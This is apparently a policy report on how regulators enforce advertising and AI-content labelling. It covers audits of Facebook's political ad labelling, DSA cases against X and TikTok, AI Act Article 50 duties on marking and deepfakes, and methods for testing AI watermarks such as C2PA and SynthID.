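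Fining brands does not help when the influencer and the brand are the same person, as with the owners of CSGO Lotto and the Italians who sold advice on getting rich. Fining a foreign brand is also difficult when it has no office or assets in the country, and the influencer may then be the only person the regulator can reach.

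## Have platforms done better when the labelling was left to them?

When a brand pays an influencer directly, the platform sees no more of the deal than the regulator does. But advertisers buy political adverts on Facebook from the company itself, so it knows that each one is an advert and which account paid for it. It only has to work out whether the advert is political and so needs a line saying who paid. This should be easier for a platform than almost any other kind of labelling.

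### How Facebook labelled political adverts

Meta, Facebook's owner, set up its system in 2018, largely without any law requiring it. The rules covered adverts by or about politicians and parties, adverts about elections, and adverts meant to influence opinion on "social issues" such as civil rights.

Facebook relied first on advertisers. Anyone who wanted to run a political advert had to prove who they were and where they lived, declare the advert as political and add a "paid for by" line (Meta, *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU*, 2025). Facebook also reviewed adverts before they ran, mostly with software, and rejected undeclared ones that it judged political. If one got through, Facebook could still take it down after its software or a user flagged it (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, 2022).

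Facebook also opened a public archive, the Ad Library, which showed every advert currently running. It kept political adverts for seven years, with estimates of their cost and audience, but removed other adverts as soon as they stopped running. Undeclared political adverts that Facebook missed were removed too, so nobody could search the archive afterwards to count them.

### The audit of 2020 and 2021

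Le Pochat and colleagues got round this by copying adverts while they were still running. They began in July 2020 with every page that had recently appeared in Facebook's reports on political advertisers, and added new pages as they turned up. Every day until February 2021 they collected the adverts these pages were running, and they checked each advert again 14 days after it first appeared to see whether Facebook had marked it as political. The sample contained 33.8 million adverts from 215,030 pages, and 4.2 million of the adverts were declared or detected as political. It left out advertisers who had never declared a political advert or been caught running one, so the audit probably understates how many adverts Facebook missed.

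To count the misses without judging for themselves what was political, the researchers looked at pages that plainly belonged to political actors, such as those of registered candidates and those whose owners had chosen the category "Politician". Facebook required these pages to declare every advert, and they declared about 95% of their 2.6 million, far above the 57% that the ASA found among British influencers. One likely reason is that Facebook could refuse to run an advert, while nobody reviews an influencer's post before it appears.

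Facebook's later checks added little. Of the 122,973 adverts that political pages did not declare, it detected 6,010, or 4.9%, within 14 days. These figures exclude adverts that Facebook rejected before they ran, because those never reached the archive. Facebook said it rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the United States between March and election day in 2020 because the advertisers had not completed its identity checks. The whole system may therefore have caught far more than 4.9%, although advertisers could resubmit a rejected advert until it passed.

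Facebook also flagged adverts that needed no label. Across all the pages, it flagged 72,678 adverts as political after they had started running. Three of the researchers read a random sample of 300 of these from American advertisers. They judged 55% non-political and 22% political, and could not agree on the other 23%. Many of the wrongly flagged adverts sold ordinary products, and the researchers suspected that some had only matched a keyword, such as those for a shop called Mayors.

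Le Pochat and colleagues put precision at 45%, counting the disputed adverts as correct flags. Without the disputed adverts, it falls to 28%. If the American error rate held everywhere, Facebook wrongly took down about 40,000 adverts and missed almost three times as many that did need a label. The researchers estimate recall at 22%, but they compare correct flags on all pages with misses on political pages alone. Other pages surely ran some undeclared political adverts, so the true figure is probably lower.

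The software made so many errors in both directions that making it stricter or more lenient would only have reduced one kind of error by increasing the other. Facebook needed better evidence about each advert. Le Pochat and colleagues recommended watching pages in political categories more closely, which would have caught many of the missed adverts with little extra work, at least until advertisers learned to choose another category.

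*Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021) reports an earlier experiment that tested only for wrongly blocked adverts. During the American campaign of 2018, researchers tried to place 238 adverts on Facebook for things like Veterans Day events and national parks, which a reviewer might mistake for politics. Facebook blocked 4.2% of them and Google none. A 4.2% error rate on harmless adverts is compatible with the later 55%, because harmless adverts far outnumber undeclared political ones, as in the ASA's alcohol checks. The researchers placed no adverts that broke the rules, so they couldn't tell whether Google was accurate or wasn't enforcing its policy.

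Facebook missed 0.85% of the adverts from political pages in the United States, but between 30% and 45% in Argentina, North Macedonia and Malaysia. Le Pochat and colleagues suggest that its software may have worked less well in languages other than English, though they note that elections and the size of the advertisers could also matter.

Facebook was no better at detecting undeclared adverts already running in the United States, however. American political pages failed to declare 11,356 adverts, and Facebook found 416 of them, or 3.7%, slightly below the worldwide rate of 4.9%. The low American figure must come mostly from advertisers declaring their adverts, and perhaps from stricter checks before adverts ran.

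Advertisers who were caught did not reliably change their behaviour. All 75 pages with the most detected adverts kept advertising, and 48 of them still declared hardly any of their adverts. When Facebook suspended political adverts in the United States after the November 2020 election, 1,018 pages that had previously declared all their adverts ran 71,426 undeclared ones.

Nobody appears to have repeated the audit on this scale, and Meta has had years to improve the system it measured. In June 2024, a narrower check by TBIJ, a British non-profit newsroom, found the same kind of failure. *Facebook failed to block thousands of political ads peddling false information* (2024) counted more than 10,000 adverts without the political label Meta required, in a search covering 20 politicians, including Marine Le Pen of France's National Rally. Meta removed such adverts when it found them, but often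 only after several days. TBIJ was looking for missed adverts, so its count doesn't show what share Meta missed.

### From single posts to whole systems

Le Pochat and colleagues could do their audit only because Facebook had chosen to show all its active adverts. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) now requires any platform with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to keep a searchable public archive of its adverts. The archive must show each advert, who paid for it, when it ran, how the advertiser targeted it and how many people it reached. It must keep every advert until a year after it last appeared, so a political advert that the platform fails to recognise no longer disappears from public view when it stops running.

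The DSA also changes what a regulator has to prove. The ASA or the FTC has to show that a particular post lacked a label. Under the DSA, the European Commission can act against a platform because its archive is incomplete or because it has not properly assessed and reduced the risks its service creates, without ruling on any single advert.

The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission found three breaches: X's paid blue checkmark deceived users, the company obstructed researchers' access to public data, and its advertising archive was too opaque and unreliable for researchers to use effectively. The fine covers all three breaches, so the penalty for the archive alone was smaller.

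The case took almost two years, as the Commission had opened it on 18 December 2023, according to Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2025). X then had 90 working days to fix the archive and researchers' access, according to IRIS Merlin's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) called the fine lower than expected and noted that the Commission had not based it on the revenues of Elon Musk's other companies.

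The Commission criticised TikTok's advert archive in preliminary findings in May 2025, but TikTok avoided a fine by promising to fix it. The Commission accepted its commitments on the same day it fined X. TikTok agreed to show each advert in full as users saw it, including the links, and to update the archive within 24 hours. It also agreed to publish advertisers' targeting criteria and the gender, age group and country of the people reached, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission accepted TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under Digital Services Act*. MLex's *TikTok’s commitments under DSA published in EU’s Official Journal* (2026) reports that the commitments bind TikTok for five years.

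A senior EU official told Agence Europe that the main aim was "not to impose fines at all costs but to see platforms comply". This resembles the ASA's preference for working with influencers, but the Commission could credibly threaten a fine. The TikTok case was no quicker than the X case. The Commission opened its first TikTok proceedings in February 2024, and TikTok had between two and 12 months from December 2025 to make the changes, according to MediaPost. The last changes could therefore arrive almost three years after the case began.

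In a later case that went beyond archives, the Commission issued preliminary findings on 3 December 2026 that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Its investigators found millions of deceptive adverts with billions of views, including some adverts that used AI to impersonate public figures, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* (2026). Meta can still contest the findings.

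### Leaving the market

The EU's regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, which has applied since 10 October 2025, turned much of what Meta had done voluntarily into law. Digital Watch's *Meta to pull all political ads in EU* reports that a political advert must carry a clear label, and that people must be able to see who sponsored it, which election or issue it concerns, how much the sponsor paid and how it was targeted. Large platforms that break the rules risk fines of up to 6% of annual turnover, according to *Meta to halt political advertising in EU from October, blames EU rules*.

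Google stopped selling political adverts in the EU on 22 September 2025, and Meta did the same on 6 October, instead of adapting their systems. TikTok had banned them worldwide in 2019. Meta's system still operates elsewhere, and in October 2026 the company announced a block on new political adverts in the last week before the American elections (Greenwood, 2026, *Meta Is Freezing Political Ads Before Election Day*).

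Meta blamed "significant operational challenges and legal uncertainties", and its most specific complaint was about the limits on targeting. It had already required labels for seven years, so labelling alone was probably not the obstacle. The campaign group Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) also argues that the EU should have kept to transparency and advertiser identity checks, and that the platforms would then probably have stayed. In the German commentary *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD* (2026), Ingo Dachwitz instead sees a calculated refusal to follow the rules.

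Either account is plausible given the sums involved. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $165 billion, so the maximum fine would have been close to $10 billion. According to Who Targets Me, German parties and other political actors spent about €14 million on political adverts in the three months before the 2025 federal election. Even a one-in-500 chance of the maximum fine would cost Meta more on average than the total spent on those adverts. Meta would probably never face the maximum, but it had little reason to take much legal risk for so little revenue.

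A platform that carries no political adverts has nothing to label, so whether withdrawal counts as compliance depends on how complete it is. The withdrawal removed most political adverts. In Hungary, the Budapest research institute Political Capital (2025) reported that most had gone from Google and Meta, though some still appeared. Before the September 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt, a few hundred adverts mentioning German parties got through on Meta but reached few people, according to Who Targets Me.

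Elsewhere Meta enforced the ban poorly. In January 2026, 14 parliamentary candidates from Fidesz, then Hungary's ruling party, placed 181 adverts on Facebook, and Meta classified and removed only 19, according to SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta’s Political Ad Ban*. Political Capital could see no difference between the adverts Meta stopped and those it let through. University of Amsterdam researchers read about 7,000 Dutch adverts published on Facebook and Instagram from the start of January and found more than 500 from parties or candidates, many of which stayed up for almost a week, according to Dutch News. In September 2026 The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* reported that Meta rejected such adverts when someone alerted it to them.

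Many of these adverts came from candidates' own pages, which should be the easiest to recognise. A ban, like a labelling rule, requires the platform to judge which adverts are political, but without declarations from honest advertisers. In the 2020 audit, advertisers had declared about 95% of the political adverts themselves. Under a ban the platform has to find them all, which was the task Facebook did worst.

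The adverts that remain also carry none of the information the regulation requires, so withdrawal meets the rules only for the adverts that disappeared. Fewer people are now paying to persuade voters, but withdrawal doesn't serve the regulation's purpose of telling voters who is paying. Broadcasters and newspapers are still in the market, so public information about political advertising in the Netherlands now comes mainly from traditional media, according to Votta in *Political Ad Spend Tracker*.

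### What outsiders can still see

Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement Gap*, used Meta's archive to follow four anonymous Facebook pages during Hungary's April 2026 election campaign. The pages ran 662 adverts with AI-generated videos, all aimed at a single constituency. One page, Kutyakalandok ("Dog Adventures"), ran 121 adverts for five videos, and Meta classified all of them as political. Yet the page had an advert running every day for 50 days. When an advert ended, the operators launched another for the same video by the next day in 96% of cases.

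Meta seems to have treated each relaunch as a new case. It had removed ten adverts for one video by 28 February, when the same video reappeared as an advert on a page created the day before. That advert ran for almost four weeks and reached 76,831 accounts, in a constituency of about 76,000 voters.

Reporting helped, but unevenly. Meta removed 61% of the adverts that Political Capital reported. Google removed none of 15, although they were substantially identical to adverts that Meta had taken down. It never replied in writing. The Mediterranean Digital Media Observatory found that candidates and anonymous buyers also got adverts onto Meta and TikTok before Cyprus's election in May 2026, and that candidates had bought many of them through their official accounts in the weeks before the vote (Carolan, 2026).

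Outsiders can see less of this advertising than they could before the withdrawal. Meta merged its political archive into the general one, which made it harder to use, and Google closed its historical archive of political adverts, according to the civil rights network Liberties. The general archive does not record when Meta classified an advert as political, and often does not show whether Meta removed an advert or its campaign ended. Voltsichina and colleagues therefore couldn't calculate how quickly Meta detected the Hungarian adverts. They also couldn't tell whether people who saw lifelike AI videos of two real candidates saw a label saying the videos were AI-generated, because the archive doesn't record that either.

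## What do the AI rules require, and which authorities police them?

Hungary's election ended before EU law required anyone to label the AI videos on those four Facebook pages. If the same pages ran them today, Article 50 of the AI Act would require the provider to mark the videos and the deployer to label them. Article 50 also requires providers to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and deployers to tell people when a system is inferring their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits. Those two duties have little to do with published content.

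The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), adopted on 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets all four duties. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably follow them until a court disagrees.

### Marks for software

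A provider has to mark the sound, images, video and text that its system makes and give people a way to detect the marks. As the Commission reads the Act, a company that embeds a watermark but gives people no way to read it is in breach. Anyone who checks a file must get an answer they can understand. The Commission wants providers to move to a common standard so that one tool could read every company's marks, but they may use their own detectors until that standard exists.

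The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Robustness covers deliberate attacks as well as ordinary changes to a file. The Act takes account of cost and the accepted state of the art, so a provider is not automatically in breach if somebody removes the mark from a picture. An authority would have to judge whether a better method was available at a reasonable cost. That judgement needs engineers, whereas Ofcom's staff can see for themselves whether a logo appeared for three seconds.

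Providers do not have to mark standard editing, or changes that don't alter the substance of the user's material. Correcting grammar, translating a text, removing red-eye and blurring a face are exempt, but summarising an article and altering the shape of somebody's body are not. The provider of an AI tool that slims a model in a photograph therefore has to mark the result. French and Norwegian retouching rules require the advertiser to tell the viewer. The AI rules require the software company to mark the image, but the viewer sees no label unless the picture also counts as a deepfake.

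The Commission also says the marking duty does not cover computer code, very short outputs such as captions, or messages sent only between machines. Free, open-source AI systems are not exempt, but the duty does not apply to someone who publishes only a model, without the software needed to make it a complete system. A hobbyist who downloads such a model and runs it at home could therefore produce unmarked pictures with no company responsible for marking them.

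### Labels for people

A deployer's notice on a deepfake must be clear, and people must get it no later than when they first see or hear the content. A line in the terms of use does not meet this requirement. If viewers are likely to join a video partway through, a notice at the start is not enough.

The biggest exception is for personal use, and the Commission applies it even to individuals who spread deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity. A supporter who, acting alone, makes a fake video of a rival candidate does not have to label it, though a party employee does.

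This makes breaches harder to prove than missing advertising labels. Once the ASA knows a brand paid for a post, it knows the post needs a label. An inspector who finds an unlabelled deepfake on an anonymous account has to show that AI made it, then find out who runs the account and why. The Hungarian pages would be a fairly easy case, because 662 election adverts are hard to describe as a purely personal activity, but a single viral clip could be much harder.

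In the Polish cases, UOKiK could fine Olimp because the brand was responsible for what its influencers posted. Under the Act, by contrast, a company that commissions an advert and leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer, so Article 50 requires only the agency to label a deepfake in the advert. The company could still be liable under consumer law if the advert misleads people.

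Platforms and broadcasters that only distribute other people's content are not deployers either. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but the AI Act doesn't oblige them to. For the largest platforms, the Digital Services Act lists prominent marking of deepfakes, and of realistic fakes made without AI, among the steps they may take to reduce risks. But a platform can choose other measures, so one unlabelled deepfake does not prove a breach.

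### Art, satire and edited text

Deployers must still disclose deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Examples from the Commission include a film with a digitally de-aged actor and a picture that mocks a politician's decisions. The Commission reads "evidently" strictly. When a deepfake is partly creative and partly informative, the ordinary disclosure rule applies.

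Only some adverts need a full AI label. The Commission would not treat a video of a realistic synthetic influencer testing a sponsored product as creative if it only shows what the product does, so it needs the full label. Consumer law separately requires the video to be recognisable as advertising. An advert with talking mice needs no AI label, because nobody would think it was real.

Article 50 also covers AI-written or AI-altered text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission interprets this broadly, to include a weather warning, an article comparing diets for a disease, or a listed company's report to investors. The rule does not cover a fantasy novel, or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked.

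No label is necessary if a person has reviewed the text and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer has to examine the substance and at least check the facts. A spelling check or a review by another AI system does not count. The exception no longer applies if AI changes the substance after the editor has approved the text.

Most professional news organisations will probably rely on this exception, since they already have editors. That makes an unlabelled article nearly impossible to judge from outside, because even if an inspector could prove that AI wrote it, whether it broke the rules would depend on what happened in the newsroom before publication. The regulator would need drafts, messages or a log of who approved what, much as Ofcom needs a contract to prove product placement. The Commission expects publishers to make the name and contact details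 of whoever is responsible easy to find, so the regulator would know whom to ask.

### The dates and the Code of Practice

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, gave providers of existing systems four extra months to add marks. It gave deployers no such extension, and systems launched after 2 August had to mark their output from the start. The marking duty has therefore applied to every provider only since 2 December 2026.

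Deepfakes made before 2 August need no label, even if they are still circulating. An inspector may therefore have to establish when a video was made, which is difficult if the file has no reliable date. For text on matters of public interest, the publication date counts instead, so an article that AI wrote in July but was published in September needs a label.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code on 10 June. Independent experts drafted it in two sections, one for providers and one for deployers. Signatories to the provider section promise to make marks as hard to remove as they can, offer a way to detect them, and test both before a system goes on sale. Signatories to the deployer section promise to put a label or icon on the content and keep internal procedures for reviewing it, according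 to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

Authorities will mainly check whether companies that signed the code keep to it, and may reduce a signatory's fine because of what it has done under the code. Other companies must show compliance another way, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's, and should expect more requests for information. An authority could still find a signatory in breach, because the preamble to the Omnibus states that these codes do not create a presumption of conformity. The Commission's description of signing as a "legally certain" way to demonstrate compliance therefore seems a little strong.

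By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July (European Commission, 2026). Of the 266, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The providers include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators.

Several large companies are missing from the list:

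- xAI, whose Grok chatbot generates images, and X, the platform that carries it
- TikTok
- the image-generator companies Midjourney and Stability AI
- Adobe, Amazon and Apple
- ElevenLabs, which sells cloned voices

Companies that have not signed the code may still mark their output, since the law applies to them anyway. Adobe, for example, helped found the main industry standard for signed metadata. But authorities can use the code as a checklist for Meta and not for X, so supervising X will take more work.

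The deployers' list is less informative. It contains advertising agencies, Greek and Lithuanian news sites, Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and many very small firms. An organisation that signs a labelling code would probably have labelled its deepfakes anyway, and the 219 signatories are a tiny share of the businesses that could make one.

### The maximum fine

Breaching Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Meta, 3% of 2024 revenue would be almost $5 billion. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two figures, and the Omnibus extends this lower limit to somewhat larger firms.

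The lower limit matters a lot for influencers, because a self-employed person counts as a small business. If an influencer's turnover is €50,000 a year, the maximum is €1,500 per fine. Even at that maximum, the expected fine would exceed a €500 gain from leaving off the label only if the chance of having to pay it were above one in three. The German authority that fined Uwe Schüder €10,500 for hidden advertising could impose that sum under Article 50 only if his turnover were at least €350,000. An authority could issue several fines for several breaches, but the Act's large headline figures are a poor guide to the risk for an individual creator.

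### Which national authorities are responsible

The Act required member states to name their market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. In the Omnibus, the EU cited delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the Act's rules on high-risk AI to December 2027. It kept the August 2026 date for Article 50, apart from the extra four months for marks.

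Germany's law implementing the AI Act came into force on 29 July 2026, four days before Article 50 did. The government submitted the bill in February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Parliament adopted Act for the implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026). The Bundestag adopted it on 11 June and the upper house agreed on 10 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026).

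Germany's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, responsible for whatever the law doesn't assign to another authority. When media service providers use AI in their services for journalism or advertising, however, the responsible authority is the one that state law names. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) describes these as the state media authorities, the same bodies that use KIVI, and adds that states may transfer their powers over AI systems to the Bundesnetzagentur.

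The media authorities had asked for this role. A submission from the Rhineland-Palatinate state chancellery (Staatskanzlei Rheinland-Pfalz) quotes their joint argument that private media needed a separate authority because no existing market surveillance body for the sector was independent of the state. The concern is reasonable because an authority that can demand a newsroom's drafts could abuse that power.

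This division will send some similar cases to different authorities. If a television channel makes an unlabelled deepfake for an advert, the case goes to the authority named by its state. If an advertising agency makes the same deepfake, the case probably goes to the Bundesnetzagentur. It is less clear who is responsible for influencers, because some publish regular programmes under their own editorial responsibility and others only post pictures. The media authorities already check whether influencers label paid posts, so one authority could check a post's advertising label and another its AI label. The Bundesnetzagentur receives all complaints and passes them on.

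Luxembourg's plan gives a media regulator the broadest role. Bill 8476 names eight authorities and puts ALIA, which supervises the country's audiovisual media, in charge of enforcing both the marking and deepfake duties. ALIA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the regulator as "set to become" a market surveillance authority, so its powers still depended on the bill. The bill would let it issue warnings, reprimands and fines.

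Ireland named 15 authorities in September 2025, including its media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. In the same month, the French government proposed dividing the duties on AI-generated content mainly between the DGCCRF and Arcom, the audiovisual regulator. The plan needed an act of parliament.

Other countries have chosen or proposed bodies that are not media regulators. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 gives market surveillance to the national cybersecurity agency, although the competition authority has the experience with influencers. Denmark, one of the first to legislate, chose its Agency for Digital Government as the main authority in May 2025. Spain's government approved a bill in March 2025 that relies mainly on a new AI supervision agency. In the Netherlands, two regulators advised the government in November 2024 to give most of the transparency work to the data protection authority. Countries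 that chose such bodies will have to build up experience of checking published content.

### What the AI Office takes over

The Commission's AI Office, not national authorities, supervises the best-known AI systems. The Omnibus gives it exclusive power over systems built on a general-purpose AI model when the same company or corporate group developed both, and over AI systems that are built into, or qualify as, a very large online platform or search engine. There are exceptions for some sensitive uses, such as policing and critical infrastructure, but few of them concern published content.

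This power does not cover a start-up's video tool built on another company's model, which remains under national supervision unless it is part of one of the largest platforms. Lawyers' summaries can make the power sound wider. For example, Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) describes it as covering systems built on general-purpose models and AI features in the largest platforms.

The AI Office's power covers a deployer only if that deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. Different authorities can therefore be responsible for the marks and the labels on a single video.

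| Case | Who checks the mark | Who checks the label |
|---|---|---|
| An agency uses ChatGPT to make a deepfake of a footballer for an advert | AI Office | National authority |
| An influencer makes a paid deepfake with a tool built into TikTok | AI Office | National authority |
| A shop makes a deepfake with a start-up's tool, built on another company's model | National authority | National authority |
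| X's marketing staff make a deepfake with Grok | AI Office | AI Office |
| A teenager makes a deepfake with ChatGPT for fun | AI Office | Nobody |

A national media regulator with all the duties, as ALIA would have, is therefore left with two kinds of case. It checks the labels of professional users such as agencies, news sites, influencers and political parties. It also checks the marks of smaller providers that build on other companies' models, or whose own models are too specialised to count as general-purpose. ALIA gives OpenAI as its example of a provider, but under the Omnibus it would not supervise whether ChatGPT marks its pictures. Coimisiún na Meán will likewise have less to do than the number of technology companies in Dublin might suggest.

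This spares the media regulator from testing the largest AI companies' watermarks, which it would struggle to do. But its inspectors will depend on those marks to show that AI made a picture, and it can't order the companies to improve them. If it suspects a breach, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request through the country's central contact point. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, and by then a campaign deepfake will usually have had its effect.

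The AI Office has stronger tools than most national regulators. It can inspect premises, order a company to open up its system, and charge up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day the company refuses to comply. It can also accept binding promises, as the Commission did from TikTok over its advertising archive. When it fines a company or accepts such promises, it must publish the decision and name the company, so outsiders should be able to follow its cases more easily than those of the 358 influencers from the European sweep.

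Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. An office with limited staff would have good reason to put those cases ahead of missing watermarks.

### Rules outside the EU

China and India put more of the work on platforms. Since 1 September 2025, Chinese rules have required both visible labels and hidden marks in a file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden marks and label AI-generated content, including content they only suspect is AI-generated. The Cyberspace Administration of China leads enforcement, working with the agencies for industry, policing and broadcasting. India amended its internet rules in February 2026 to require labels on realistic synthetic content. Its largest social media services must ask users whether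 a post is AI-generated and use technical means to check the answer. The electronics and IT ministry oversees the rules, and a platform that ignores them can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post.

South Korea and California concentrate on the companies that supply the AI, as Article 50's marking duty does. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires them to tell users that output is AI-generated and to label deepfakes clearly. The science and ICT ministry can fine them up to 30 million won (less than €20,000) but has promised not to for at least the first year. California's AI Transparency Act covers companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. They must put hidden marks in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool. The state's attorney general and local government lawyers can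 seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. From January 2027, large platforms in California must also show users the information in any such marks that a file contains.

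## Can a regulator check that AI systems mark what they produce?

A regulator can check whether a company's AI system marks its output by opening an account, generating some pictures and looking for the marks. Since it knows that AI made every picture, it can count the ones without a mark. By contrast, to prove that an influencer hid an advert, it has to find out about a payment it never saw. How much the regulator learns from testing an AI system depends on how the marks work and who can read them.

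### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group whose leading members include Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI. When an image generator makes a picture, its software writes a short record naming the tool. The software adds a hash, a short code that depends on every byte of the file, then signs the record with a private key that only the generator's company holds.

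Anyone can later check the signature against the company's public certificate and recalculate the hash without the company's help. If both match, the record came from the company and nobody has changed the file since.

The weakness is that the record travels with the file but is not part of the picture. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) explain in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* that the link between the two holds only while the bytes stay the same. Resizing the picture, taking a screenshot or uploading it to a platform can remove the record or make it invalid.

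### Watermarks in pictures

A watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive changes that destroy metadata. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's watermark, SynthID, which uses two neural networks. Once a picture has been generated, an encoder alters its pixels too slightly for people to notice. A decoder can later examine any picture and calculate a score for whether the watermark is there.

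Google turns the score into a yes or no by choosing a threshold. It runs the decoder on a large set of unmarked pictures and picks a score that very few of them exceed (one in 1,000 in the paper's comparison). A lower threshold would catch more damaged watermarks but also wrongly flag more unmarked pictures.

A stronger watermark survives more editing but is easier to see. This trade-off is hardest for pictures with little detail, such as logos, sketches and black-and-white photographs. Gowal and colleagues note that leaving some content unmarked can improve the trade-off considerably, so an inspector should include low-detail pictures in any test.

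By October 2025 Google had put its SynthID watermark on more than ten billion images and video frames. OpenAI added SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to audio in July (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also lists Apple and ElevenLabs, which have not signed the code, as SynthID partners.

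### Watermarks in text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several choices would work equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and…", where the next word could be "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine it instead. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can check whether the choices in a passage match the key more often than chance would explain.

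The method works only where the model can choose between several suitable words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so that word can't carry any of the watermark. Computer code has the same problem, because a different word would often break the program.

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's published watermarking method. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the public version on two freely downloadable models. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages, the detector found the watermark in 39% of marked passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 56% to 59% of those of 400 tokens. On code it did little better than guessing. They used a simple detector and didn't test Claude or Gemini, so the companies' own systems may do better.

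Editing weakens the signal further. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, model an editor who replaces tokens at random. In a typical SynthID-Text set-up, each token's contribution to the signal depends on the token itself and the four before it. If the editor replaces one token in ten, the chance that all five survive is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

The detector can't separate the contributions that survived from the noise, so it needs nearly three times as much text (1 / 0.59² ≈ 2.9) to reach the same confidence. A passage that was long enough before light editing may be too short afterwards.

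### Who holds the detector

Checking a watermark normally requires the provider's own decoder or key, so a regulator depends on the company it is checking. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) deals with this through promises by signatories to put both signed metadata and a watermark on pictures, sound and video. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens.

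Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers can use signatories' detection tools free of charge as often as they like. Companies may restrict their text detectors to verified experts for now, because the results can mislead. On request, each tool must supply a signed result that includes the time and a hash of the file, which an inspector could keep as evidence.

Not all of the tools are open to the public. Anyone can use Gemini, Search and Chrome to check images, video and audio for Google's watermark, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. OpenAI's public tool covers images and audio. Anthropic offers a free checker for files, but its text detector is in a private preview open to regulators and other eligible organisations, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

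Signatories may test their marks against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. The code calls for "low error rates" but sets no threshold, so a company can pass a test that it designed and graded itself. A regulator can ask for the records, but it also has good reason to run its own test.

### A compliance test

Such a test could go as follows:

1. Open ordinary accounts, without telling the company, for each way of using the system, such as the app, the website and the interface for software developers.
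2. Generate outputs from a varied list of prompts, including plain logos, realistic people, and short and long texts in several languages.
3. Run the provider's detector on the untouched files, and record the results for metadata and watermarks separately.
4. Run it on material that certainly has no mark, such as staff members' own photographs and writing.
5. Compress, crop and screenshot copies of the outputs, upload them to a platform and download them again, then repeat the check.

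Tests need to include unmarked material because otherwise a detector that gave a positive result for everything would pass. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that the detectors for TrustMark, an openly available image watermark, detected a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the version. They advise checking for the specific message a watermark should contain, rather than for any watermark.

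A regulator that tests only the app could miss failures elsewhere. Anthropic lists six older Claude models whose text may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the settings that control how varied the wording is. Users of the app would never encounter this failure, but customers of a company that builds a product on one of those models might.

A regulator should also remove the metadata from some copies to test whether the watermark works alone. The code lets providers keep a log of past outputs as an additional measure, and a detector that checks the log could recognise a file without a working watermark. The detector's results are supposed to show which technique they are based on, as far as technically feasible.

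The fifth step has no agreed pass mark. The code says marks should survive ordinary handling, including compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning, but it sets no minimum detection rate. An authority would have to compare providers and ask those with the lowest detection rates why they can't match what others achieve at a similar cost.

### How many outputs to test

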